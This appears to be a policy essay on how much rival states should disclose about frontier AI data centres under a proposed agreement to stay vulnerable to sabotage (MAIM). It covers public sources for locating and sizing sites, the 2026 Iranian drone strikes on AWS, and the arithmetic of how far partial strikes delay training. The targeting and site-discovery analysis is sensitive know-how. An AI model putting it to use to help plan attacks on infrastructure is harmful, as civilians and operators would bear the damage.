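# How much to disclose about AI sites: keeping them open to attack by rivals without helping thieves

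## What an agreement to stay vulnerable is, and why it conflicts with secrecy

In a vulnerability agreement, rival states agree not to harden or hide their leading AI projects so well that the other could not disable them by cyberattack or physical attack. Each accepts this exposure because the other does the same. The aim is to keep either state from building an AI so far ahead of everyone else's that it could dominate the rest. No two states have signed such an agreement. The idea dates from a 2025 proposal and borrows from Cold War arms control, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles.

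An agreement to stay vulnerable requires each side to know something about the other's AI sites, because a state can threaten only what it can find. But the companies that run those sites keep facts about them secret so that nobody steals the AI models inside.

### Weights, sites and two kinds of attack

A trained AI model consists largely of its model weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model or remove its safeguards without repeating the research that produced it. A copy of a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a consumer hard drive.

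A frontier site is a data centre that trains, stores or runs the most capable models, and so holds their weights. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily.

Destroying an AI site's hardware stops the owner from training or running models there until the site is rebuilt, but it doesn't give the attacker a model. The weights may well survive, since the owner can keep copies elsewhere. Stealing the weights gives the thief a copy that nobody can recall, while the owner keeps everything it had and may not know about the theft.

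The two attackers also need different information. To hit a building from the air, a state needs to know its location and have some confidence about what goes on inside. The location is of little use to a thief, who would gain much more from knowing the site's internal layout, including where the operator stores the weights and how it guards them. If these were the only two kinds of attack, the agreement would be fairly easy to draft, because each side could declare its addresses and keep its layouts secret. But the 2025 proposal also relies on attacks that fall between the two.

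### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

That proposal came from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper considers the prospect of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. A state that alone controlled such a system might invent weapons that undo nuclear deterrence, while a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Rivals would see their survival at stake in both cases, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect them to disable the project rather than wait to find out which case they were in. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

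The threatened attacks form an escalation ladder. The first step is espionage, by which a state learns what its rival is building. The next is covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Open cyberattacks follow, then physical attacks on data centres, which the authors think are probably unnecessary. The last step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state that objects to a rival's project can start with the milder steps, show that it is serious, and leave the rival time to stop. The authors most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own and each generation designs the next.

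Part of MAIM is a prediction that states may sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone signs an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes this prediction, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which lays out several courses the world might take, also allows that a regime of threatened sabotage may be the default. It adds that, for this regime to be stable, each side needs enough visibility into the other's projects and the means to sabotage them. The rest of MAIM is recommendation. Hendrycks and Khoja write that its minimal forms need no new treaty, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Disclosure terms belong to those more stable forms.

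Critics have raised several objections to the proposal. Some doubt that rivals can observe AI progress well enough to act on it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, object that the threat of attack may not deter at all, because a state that halts its programme loses about as much as it would in an attack and so might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state bent on racing, because such a state has to spend heavily on hardening its sites, which leaves less for research. If it also rejects demands for transparency, they argue, its rivals have ample evidence of what it intends. The reply is reasonable, but it relies heavily on transparency, and a refusal to disclose can count as evidence of bad intent only if both sides have settled what a well-behaved state would disclose.

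Covert sabotage can require much the same access as stealing weights, which is not one of the threatened attacks. An intruder who can tamper with a model from inside often has enough access to copy it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On this view, some exposure to theft helps prevent war.

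Good security therefore makes deterrence less stable. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest solely on the threat of ballistic attack, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. A developer that secures its networks against thieves may thus leave its country's rival with only violent options.

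### The 1972 precedent and its limits

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model for states agreeing to stay vulnerable. The reasoning behind the treaty was that a state might dare to strike first if it could shoot down incoming missiles, so both states would be safer without that ability. Under the treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each party agreed not to build a missile defence of its national territory. Each could keep two small defended areas with at most a hundred launchers in each, and a 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want comparable understandings against fortified data centres. A state that fortified its AI sites so well that rivals couldn't attack them would gain roughly what a missile shield would have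 given it in 1972, the freedom to act without fear of the response.

The treaty required little disclosure. Under Article XII, each side checked the other's compliance using its own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors or use deliberate concealment to defeat them, though neither had to change its existing construction practices. A joint commission dealt with doubtful cases, and any further information a party gave it was voluntary. The treaty did not provide for inspectors. For drafters today, it suggests that a duty not to hide things can partly replace a duty to disclose them, without revealing anything about the inside of a building.

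In other respects the precedent fits AI badly. The treaty limited the defence of targets whose locations were public, above all cities, whereas a rival has to find an AI project before it can attack it. The rival must also know what the project is currently doing, because MAIM depends on acting before the project succeeds, while nuclear deterrence depends on retaliating after an attack. Observing an AI project could also help a rival steal from it, but photographing a launcher didn't help anyone acquire the missile. Finally, interceptors only stopped missiles, while the locks, vetted staff and closed networks of an AI site keep out both thieves and saboteurs. A clause against hardening therefore has to specify which protections it forbids, and the 1972 treaty provides no model for that.

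It is also doubtful that the stronger party would sign. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that some strategic arms agreements rested partly on parity and on accepted mutual vulnerability. A race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. A state that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to warn others of what it is doing, though the weaker party would welcome the same terms. Daley's argument concerns an agreement to declare and monitor large training runs, which demands less of the parties than staying open to attack, so the doubt is stronger here.

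The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let either party leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 and left on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. A state that leaves such a treaty can start building the defences it had given up, but it cannot take back what it has told the other side. The former partner can still use what it learned about an AI site until the owner moves or rebuilds it, so a drafter has to weigh each disclosure as though the agreement might end the following year.

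### Where the proposal pulls against itself

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang ask for both openness and secrecy in their strategy. To keep deterrence stable, they want transparency into data centres, including inspections, so that states need not rely on espionage alone. They hope AI systems might one day do some of the inspecting and report little more than a pass or fail. To keep advanced chips away from terrorists, they recommend physical inspections and round-the-clock monitoring by tamper-evident cameras. They also want states to secure model weights against rogue actors, because states cannot deter terrorist groups the way they deter each other.

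Each request is sensible on its own, but an inspector who walks through a building to confirm its purpose also learns something of its layout, and a camera inside records that layout all day. The same problem arose in nuclear arms control. In early 1963, Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States asked for seven, and the two sides disagreed on other points as well. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have given real assurance, but they would also have given each side a chance to spy. The treaty that the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive checking.

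The authors' answer is to aim security at terrorists and disloyal insiders. They consider protection that could stop a superpower, the highest of the five grades in RAND's scheme, implausible for now and ruinous to competitiveness. If the rival can get in anyway, showing it the site does less harm. This was a defensible description of 2025, and Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most AI companies remarkably lax. It is a weaker guide to what a government would sign. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (November 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, were recruiting from the intelligence agencies to defend themselves against foreign states. Companies that pay for such defences have evidently not accepted that a superpower will steal their weights. Their rivals have no easy way to tell whether the new defences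 are meant to stop theft or sabotage.

### Three audiences, one of them a thief

A disclosed fact can reach three audiences: the treaty partner, other states and criminals, and the public. Only the partner needs to know it, because the agreement fails if the partner can't find its targets. But the partner is also among the most capable thieves. In September 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reported a joint warning from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA about large-scale Chinese distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation uses a model's ordinary outputs, so facts about buildings don't affect it, but the warning is hard to dismiss as evidence of motive.

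Information about AI sites is worth stealing even without the model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, the secrets concerned the hardware and software that Google's supercomputing data centre uses to train and serve large models. Ding had been setting up an AI company in China and had told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. A thorough inspection report on a frontier AI site could contain the same kind of material.

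Other states and criminals are not parties to the agreement and have no right to its information, but they still pose a threat. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) reports a New York Times investigation, based on court records and more than twenty interviews, which found that American AI companies face spies from Russia and Persian Gulf states as well as China, and from corporate competitors. The two treaty partners have much the same interest in preventing theft by outsiders. Neither gains if a terrorist group obtains a frontier model, so each has a reason to keep the other's declarations confidential, provided that its own files are safe from theft.

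People who live beside a frontier site have an interest in knowing that their government has promised to leave it open to attack. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a plain-language summary of the proposal, lists building data centres away from cities among the conditions for a stable regime. But any information given to the public also reaches intelligence services and criminal groups.

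Confidentiality therefore solves only part of the problem. A sealed declaration can keep a fact from criminals and third countries, but the partner reads the declaration, so the only ways to protect a fact from the partner are to leave it out or state it less precisely. For every item on the list, the drafter has to decide who gets which facts, and in how much detail.

In an invented example, State A runs a site called Larkfield that State B wants to be able to strike. Disclosing the site's coordinates probably does A little harm if B's satellites have already photographed the buildings. The guard arrangements would help a thief far more than a bomber, so A would be foolish to disclose them. It is harder to decide whether A should disclose that it keeps the weights of its best model only at Larkfield. B's military planners would learn from this which site matters most, but B's intelligence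 service would also learn where to send its thieves.

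## Finding out what is already known about AI sites

When a state declares facts about its AI sites, it gives away only what its rival did not already know. The first step in drafting disclosure terms is therefore to list what outsiders can learn about these sites without the owner's help.

A rival may learn something from a declaration even when every item in it is already public. The declaration can replace the rival's rough estimates with exact figures. A government that certifies its list as complete also reveals that it has no other sites, which a rival could hardly establish by searching.

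### Announcements, permits and power connections

Much of what outsiders know comes from the companies themselves. Google publishes a directory of its data centres, and Elon Musk has posted several times about the two Colossus sites of his company xAI. Contractors can disclose just as much. According to the *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI data centres, the developer Crusoe's 2024 impact report gave the power capacity and number of chips for a site in Abilene, Texas. That site is part of OpenAI's Stargate programme.

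Company statements are also advertising, so they can be wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares press releases about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with images of the site. The builder, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork seems to have neared completion only around August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later said the first phase would be finished in December 2026.

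Permits are harder to embellish. Data centres keep backup generators, usually diesel, and because these pollute the air, an American operator normally needs an air quality permit. The permit gives the number and size of the generators, from which an analyst can often estimate the site's peak power demand, though the largest sites increasingly install too little backup to cover that demand. Applications may also include the address, the owner, the number of planned buildings and even blueprints, so part of a site's layout may already be public. Ungovr's guide *Data Center Data Sources* points to the US Environmental Protection Agency's registry of facilities and to California's registers of air permits and backup generators. However, permits describe plans, which owners often change.

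A site that draws hundreds of megawatts also appears in power industry records. The grid operator MISO reported large new loads in 2024, many of them data centres. In May 2025 the Memphis utility announced that it was supplying xAI with 150 megawatts and that xAI had asked for 150 more. Outsiders can check such records against each other and photographs. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 there by April 2025. After residents complained, the company began to remove the extra turbines.

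### Pictures from space

Anyone can get satellite images. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free pictures at ten metres per pixel, enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Commercial firms sell images at 30 centimetres per pixel or better, which show individual fans on a roof. A recent high-resolution picture costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, a trivial sum for a government.

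Analysts recognise a modern AI data centre by its outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation, whereas a warehouse of the same size has loading bays. Larger sites are harder to disguise because they must release more heat. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* adds that thousands of people from several organisations help build a gigawatt site (about 3,000 were at work in Abilene in July 2025). It concludes that a project of this size is much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was.

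Pictures taken before the roof goes on can show more, such as foundations that may indicate where the rows of server racks will stand. An analyst can use these to estimate how many racks the hall will hold. Part of the floor plan may therefore be exposed before the site opens, even if the owner wants to keep it secret.

The Federation of American Scientists also warns that ordinary satellite images, though good for following construction, are poor for finding a data centre from scratch or watching a finished one operate. Clouds block the view, and smaller data centres may occupy ordinary commercial buildings. In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that it is difficult to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from satellite images. They were right that overhead images cannot show the chips, but later estimates of power have been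 better than their argument suggests.

Thermal images may help show whether finished sites are running. The satellite company SatVu released a picture of a large American cryptocurrency mining centre that, it said, made clear which parts were active and which dormant. The picture resolves details of about 3.5 metres and probably dates from 2023, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. A SatVu executive told the trade publication Payload that the company's images can also catch the moment when a data centre switches on its cooling. SatVu has an interest in promoting these images because it sells them, and one picture of a mining centre is weak evidence about AI sites. But its claims are plausible, since busy chips give off heat. SatVu launched a second thermal satellite in March 2026, so more evidence should follow. Heat can show that a hall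 is working, but not what its chips are computing.

### Epoch AI's map of large data centres

Epoch AI's database shows how much a small organisation can learn by combining these sources. Its staff find sites through news reports, company statements, social media and other databases, and sometimes by accident. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they found new ones belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. After a newspaper reported that Amazon had data centres in a Mississippi county, they could search satellite images of the county because they already knew what Amazon's buildings looked like.

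They then estimate how much computing each site can do. Where the chips are unknown, they start from the cooling equipment, using a statistical model built on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The calculation for Larkfield, State A's invented site, might go as follows:

1. Images show 100 cooling units, and the model gives each a capacity of 2.2 megawatts, or 220 megawatts in all.
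2. Some of the heat comes from lighting and power supplies. Dividing by 1.1 to allow for this leaves 200 megawatts for the computing equipment, which Epoch AI calls IT power.
3. The cooling and other support systems also use electricity. Multiplying by 1.2, the default for the big cloud companies, gives 240 megawatts for the whole site.
4. If Larkfield's owner was buying chips that use 1,000 watts each shortly before the site opened, and the rest of the equipment adds 74 per cent, the site has room for about 115,000 chips.

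Epoch AI reports that its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. For Larkfield that means between about 143 and 280 megawatts. In the two cases where the staff learned the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where they had some other figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, since Epoch AI had tuned it on the same reference data. The model also depends on the staff recognising the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin they mistook one kind of cooler for another and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts, which they rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans outside.

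The chip count is less certain than the power estimate because it also depends on a guess about which chips the owner installed. To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI converts each site's chip count into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance.

The database has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented 13 American sites in November 2025, with about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44 per cent. Epoch AI's latest figures cover 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads, which is nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Epoch AI put their share of world capacity at 46 per cent on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30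 to 79 per cent.

For a vulnerability agreement, the share of the very largest sites that has been mapped matters more, and it is probably higher. Much of the unmapped capacity may be in data centres under 100 megawatts, which attract less attention. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI says it believes the database captures most of the sites that have held or will hold the size record between 2024 and 2028. A map of large buildings is a fair guide to where companies can train the biggest models, but a poor guide to where they keep copies of the weights, which need very little room.

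Analysts do not agree on which site is the largest. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they have the same operator or hardware owner and are within roughly 10 kilometres of each other. It ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis first, at 1,246 megawatts. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* explains that the research firm SemiAnalysis uses other methods and ranks the campuses differently. Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, for instance, each include several campuses. An agreement that requires states to declare every site above some size needs its own definition of "site", or a state could avoid declaring a large site by dividing it into several small ones.

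### How operators keep their sites quiet

No public register lists every data centre, and operators decide whether to publish an address. Finished buildings can be too plain to identify from above unless the analyst already knows where to look. Secrecy is strongest while a developer is still choosing land.

At that stage developers commonly ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, reports that developers want to hide possible tenants, financing and engineering plans, and to keep nearby towns from learning which properties they are considering. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) covers a review of over 30 proposals in 14 states. In most, officials had signed nondisclosure agreements and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies.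 According to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*, 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with a built, approved or proposed data centre had such an agreement. The local news site FXBG Advance found that two Virginia counties withheld the names of the companies they had signed with.

Secrecy agreements can hide a very large project for a long time. Wisconsin Watch's *At least four local governments in Wisconsin signed data center secrecy deals* reports that officials in Beaver Dam, a city of 16,000 people, kept a billion-dollar Meta data centre quiet for more than a year. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) uses public records to show that at least five Louisiana state senators and every member of the board that negotiated one deal signed agreements under the code names "Project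 Lightning" and "Project Pixel". Buyers also keep their names out of land records. Quartz (2026) explains that a developer can form a shell company in Delaware or Nevada without naming its owners, and can have an intermediary negotiate for an unnamed principal.

The secrecy isn't universal, and it doesn't last. Local leaders in Wyoming's main data centre areas said they had never signed a nondisclosure agreement (McFarland, 2026, *Wyoming Local Officials Say They Never Signed Data Center Nondisclosure Agreements*). A communications consultant who works for developers told Saxena that such a project is the "worst kept secret ever", because the construction workers tell the whole town.

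These agreements therefore mostly delay disclosure. But a year's delay is long in this industry, because the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. A rival watching by satellite would see the ground being cleared, but might not know for months which company was behind it.

### Rules that force disclosure

Residents have begun to push back, mainly over electricity, water and tax breaks. According to Miller's *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (2026), lawmakers in more than a dozen American states had proposed by August 2026 to stop public bodies from signing these nondisclosure agreements, but only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure. Business groups opposed the bills. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that one Pennsylvania bill had passed the House but was still waiting in the Senate. A similar bill in Minnesota,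 *SF 4548* (Minnesota Legislature, 2026), would bar local elected officials from entering certain nondisclosure agreements.

Older public records laws have probably revealed more so far. According to the Minnesota House of Representatives, an agreement stopped the city of Hermantown from sharing information about a planned Google data centre until someone filed a request under the state's Data Practices Act.

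Some companies have acted without waiting for the law to change. Microsoft promised in March 2026 to stop using nondisclosure agreements with local governments. By October Amazon had stopped too, and in early November OpenAI made the same pledge, though it kept narrow protections for confidential business information. Saxena points out that the pledges do not always bind partners and contractors. One OpenAI project in Wisconsin is still subject to two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency.

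Foreign rivals can read the same files, though the records weren't designed for that purpose. The more the public learns about American sites, the less the United States would give away by declaring them. If a government sealed its permit records for security reasons, declaring its sites would give away more, and a treaty partner might reasonably suspect it of hiding something.

### American and Chinese sites compared

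The Epoch AI database consists mostly of American sites, partly because the United States has more of the largest ones and partly because thousands of its local governments put permits online. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to balance its coverage, but finds that many places publish no permits.

For China, totals are easier to find than the locations of individual sites. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, gives a 2023 total of 633 large and very large data centres of all kinds. Such counts help a rival judge how many sites it has yet to find, but not where they are. Even the country's total computing power is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it between 1.8 and 4.8 million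 H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

Analysts can learn a good deal about a Chinese site once they know where it is. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. Epoch used the coloured smears that moving fans leave in satellite images to judge that buildings had started operating, and in one case it also used cars parked outside. When a local government announced a completion filing for another building in September 2026, Epoch used it to predict an opening in December. It estimates that the campus has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 1.5 million at Colossus 2. Its chip estimates depend partly on local reports of how full the area's server racks are, and officials could stop releasing those figures.

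A Chinese site that outsiders have identified can thus be nearly as visible as an American one. The gap between the two countries is widest for unidentified sites and for details that only a permit would reveal. If both countries declared the same items, China would probably reveal more new information. How much more depends on what American intelligence already knows. ChinaTalk hopes that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's computing power, which suggests that well-informed outsiders don't know whether it has one.

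### What outsiders cannot see

All these sources lack the most important facts about a frontier site. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it, or how much of it each tenant uses. AI developers rent much of their computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, so they often don't own the chips that run their models, and the contracts are usually secret. The users of a few flagship sites are known because the companies advertise them. For example, Epoch AI can list Abilene under OpenAI, although Oracle owns the chips there.

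Outsiders also can't tell what a site is doing for its tenant. The same hall might be used to train a new model this month and to answer customers' questions the next, and it would look much the same from above. Its heat and electricity use might offer hints, but none of the projects described here reports using them or anything else to distinguish training from answering questions. This is a problem for a vulnerability agreement, because its parties most want to know when a rival is training something dangerous.

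The location of the weights is even better hidden. Permits and power contracts don't mention it, and satellites can't detect a copy being moved. Information about the guards and the staff with access is similarly well hidden. Construction crews are large and tend to talk, but they mostly know about the building.

### An inventory of known and hidden facts

In the table, "public" means anyone can find the fact in records or cheap images. "Discoverable" means a state with good satellites and patient analysts could probably work it out without an inside source. "Hidden" means the state would need an inside source or the owner's cooperation. The "discoverable" category is partly guesswork, because intelligence services do not publish what they can see.

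| Fact | Large American site | Large Chinese site |
|---|---|---|
| Location and buildings | Public once construction starts | Public for some sites, otherwise discoverable |
| Progress of construction | Public | Public for some sites, otherwise discoverable |
| Owner | Usually public, sometimes after a year or more | Public for some sites, otherwise uncertain |
| Power capacity | Public as an estimate, often in permits too | Public as an estimate for some sites, otherwise discoverable |
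| Type and number of chips | Public as a rough estimate, exact figures mostly hidden | Rougher estimate, exact figures mostly hidden |
| Whether a hall is running | Discoverable | Discoverable |
| Complete list of the country's sites | Discoverable with gaps | Discoverable with larger gaps |
| Tenant of a particular hall | Hidden unless announced | Hidden unless announced |
| What a tenant is training | Hidden | Hidden |
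| Where the weights are and how the operator guards them | Hidden | Hidden |
| Staff with access to the weights | Hidden | Hidden |

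## Deciding what a rival must know to be able to strike

Anyone can already see most large AI buildings, so a list of sites helps a military planner mainly by supplying facts that outsiders can't see. Which of those facts matter depends on how the planner intends to attack.

### What each means of attack requires

A state planning to attack an unhardened building from the air needs to know where it is, what it is for, and roughly how much of the project's computing power it holds, since that largely determines how long the attack will delay the work. The state needs to know very little about the layout. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) cites an insurance executive who compares data centres to giant warehouses full of expensive equipment. Their owners can do little to harden them against bombs and drones.

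A cyberattack depends on access to the project's networks, and a street address provides almost none. The people who administer a site may work in another city, and attackers may get in through a supplier's software or an employee's account. The attackers' distance from the site also matters little. In 2024, according to Georgia Tech, Ukrainian hackers destroyed data held in a Russian data centre with military ties.

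Other means fall between these two or outside them. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists unattributed damage to a site's power and communications links among the milder forms of sabotage. The attacker would need the site's address and some local knowledge. A state could also cut off the supply of chips without knowing where any data centre is. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

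| Means of attack | What the attacker must know | What a list of sites adds |
|---|---|---|
| Attack from the air | Position, purpose and rough size | Most of it |
| Damage to outside connections | Position and surroundings | Some of it |
| Cyberattack | A way into the networks | Almost nothing |
| Sabotage by an insider | A person with access | Almost nothing |
| Blocking chip supplies | The suppliers | Nothing |

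Disclosure therefore helps the most violent threats most and the mildest ones least. This is a problem for MAIM, whose escalation ladder is meant to start with espionage and quiet sabotage. Drafters can't fix it by requiring more disclosure, because facts that would help a rival's hackers sabotage a model would usually also help them steal it. If the parties want cyberattack to remain a real option, they have to limit how well each side defends its networks, which a list of site addresses doesn't do.

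### The Gulf strikes of 2026

Until 2026 nobody had tested how much an attacker needs to know to put a large commercial data centre out of action. Early on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone came down nearby. Iran was retaliating for a joint American and Israeli military campaign. According to the Uptime Institute, an industry body cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, this was the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud company.

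AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centres that are meant to fail separately. Two of the three zones in the Emirates went offline on the first day. In Bahrain, AWS confirmed a new disruption on 24 March, after further drone attacks, and the Financial Times reported another drone strike on 1 April. The whole Bahrain region went offline only in April, when it lost a second zone, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*. On 30 April Amazon said it expected repairs to take several months.

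Some of the later reports are less certain. Iran claimed on 2 April to have attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but AGSI, a Gulf research institute, describes only limited shrapnel damage to an Oracle building from an interception overhead. In July Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation at the time, but Goldman later treated the attack as real and mentioned satellite images of extensive damage. Goldman counts at least five data centres attacked by the two sides. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit an Iranian state bank's data centre in Tehran.

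On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore the Bahrain region or one of the zones in the Emirates. It was still working on the other two. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, which suggests the region will be out of service for most of a year at least.

The attackers seem to have done this knowing little more than where the sites were. Journalist Jeremy Kahn observed that the cloud runs on buildings with addresses, which drones can hit. The Bahrain site went down even though the first drone missed it. Dennis Murphy, a researcher at Georgia Tech, suggests that Iran may have chosen the sites in the Emirates because they were large and fairly fragile and had no air defences of their own.

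But RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence institute, considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used those data centres. Iran's Revolutionary Guards told state media that one aim of the attacks was to find out what role the facilities played. The damage outsiders could observe was largely civilian, including banking and payment outages.

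That may have been good enough for Iran, since disruption and fear were useful in themselves. But a state trying to stop one particular AI project would fail if it knocked out a bank's computers and left the training run going in the next town. Whether such an attack is lawful also depends on what the data centre is used for. RUSI explains that a state may attack a data centre with both civilian and military uses only if the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. An attacker who can't tell what runs inside can hardly make that comparison. Cloud companies don't publish where they run each customer's work, and the work can be moved. AWS told its customers to move theirs after the strikes. A large training run is probably harder to move, because few other sites have enough suitable chips idle.

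The Gulf sites were ordinary cloud data centres within range of cheap drones in the middle of a war, so the attacks on them are weak evidence of how easily China could reach a building in Texas, or the United States one in Inner Mongolia. They are better evidence of how owners react. By September the Emirates were revising plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the country is considering underground data centres. If the Emirates manage to bury buildings that Hendrycks and Khoja thought too large and hot to bury easily, other governments will learn that hardening is feasible, and a clause against hardening will be harder to negotiate.

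### How long a partial strike delays a training run

A rival will rarely know every site. Suppose State A is about to begin a six-month training run, and State B knows of sites holding 80 per cent of the computing power A can use for it. If B disables all of them on the first day, a fifth of the computing power remains and the run takes five times as long, or 30 months. Had B known of 90 per cent, a tenth would remain and the run would take 60 months. In general, a run that needs *T* months on all the hardware needs *T* / (1 − *f*) months once a fraction *f* of it is gone.

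These figures assume that A rebuilds nothing, which is unrealistic over five years because the largest sites now go from bare land to operation in less than two years. The last column of the table shows the results if A continues the run on its surviving hardware and restores full capacity after 18 months.

| Share of computing power disabled | Length of run with no rebuilding | Length if A rebuilds in 18 months |
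|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 months | 12 months |
| 80% | 30 months | 20.4 months |
| 90% | 60 months | 22.2 months |
| 100% | Never finishes | 24 months |

If A can rebuild, a complete list gains B less than four months over a list that covers 80 per cent. This should reassure both sides, because B can pose a serious threat without knowing every small site, and A can argue for leaving small sites off the list because the threat would still be credible. If B could also strike the new buildings, or if A couldn't get replacement chips, the result would move back towards the middle column.

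The calculation relies on several other assumptions, most of which favour the attacker. It measures the share destroyed against *all* the computing power that A could put on the run. If B destroyed 80 per cent of the chips assigned to the run, but A had an equal number elsewhere answering customers' questions, A could switch those over and lose almost no time. A might also find better methods, and if these halved the computing the run needs, 30 months would become 15. But the calculation could understate the delay, because it assumes that the surviving hardware can take over the run smoothly, which it may not if it is old or scattered.

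The longer B waits to strike, the more complete its list of sites has to be. If B strikes with *r* months of the run to go, and A has saved its progress somewhere safe, the added delay is *r* × *f* / (1 − *f*). Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it sets AI development back by at least six months. At the start of a six-month run, B can cause that much delay by disabling half of A's computing power. With two months to go it must disable 75 per cent, and with one month to go about 86 per cent.

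### Why copies of the weights survive

Destroying a model is harder than delaying one, because A needs only one surviving copy of its weights. Suppose A keeps three copies in different places, and B has an 80 per cent chance of finding each, independently of the others. B finds all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, so at least one copy survives in almost half of cases. With ten copies, B's chance of finding them all falls to about 11 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of finding all the copies when there are only three, B would need a chance of more than 98 per cent of finding each one.

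Assuming independence overstates B's chance of finding every copy if A is trying to hide one, because the weights fit on a hard drive and A would choose a place unlike the others. It understates that chance if A has carelessly kept every copy in the same few buildings.

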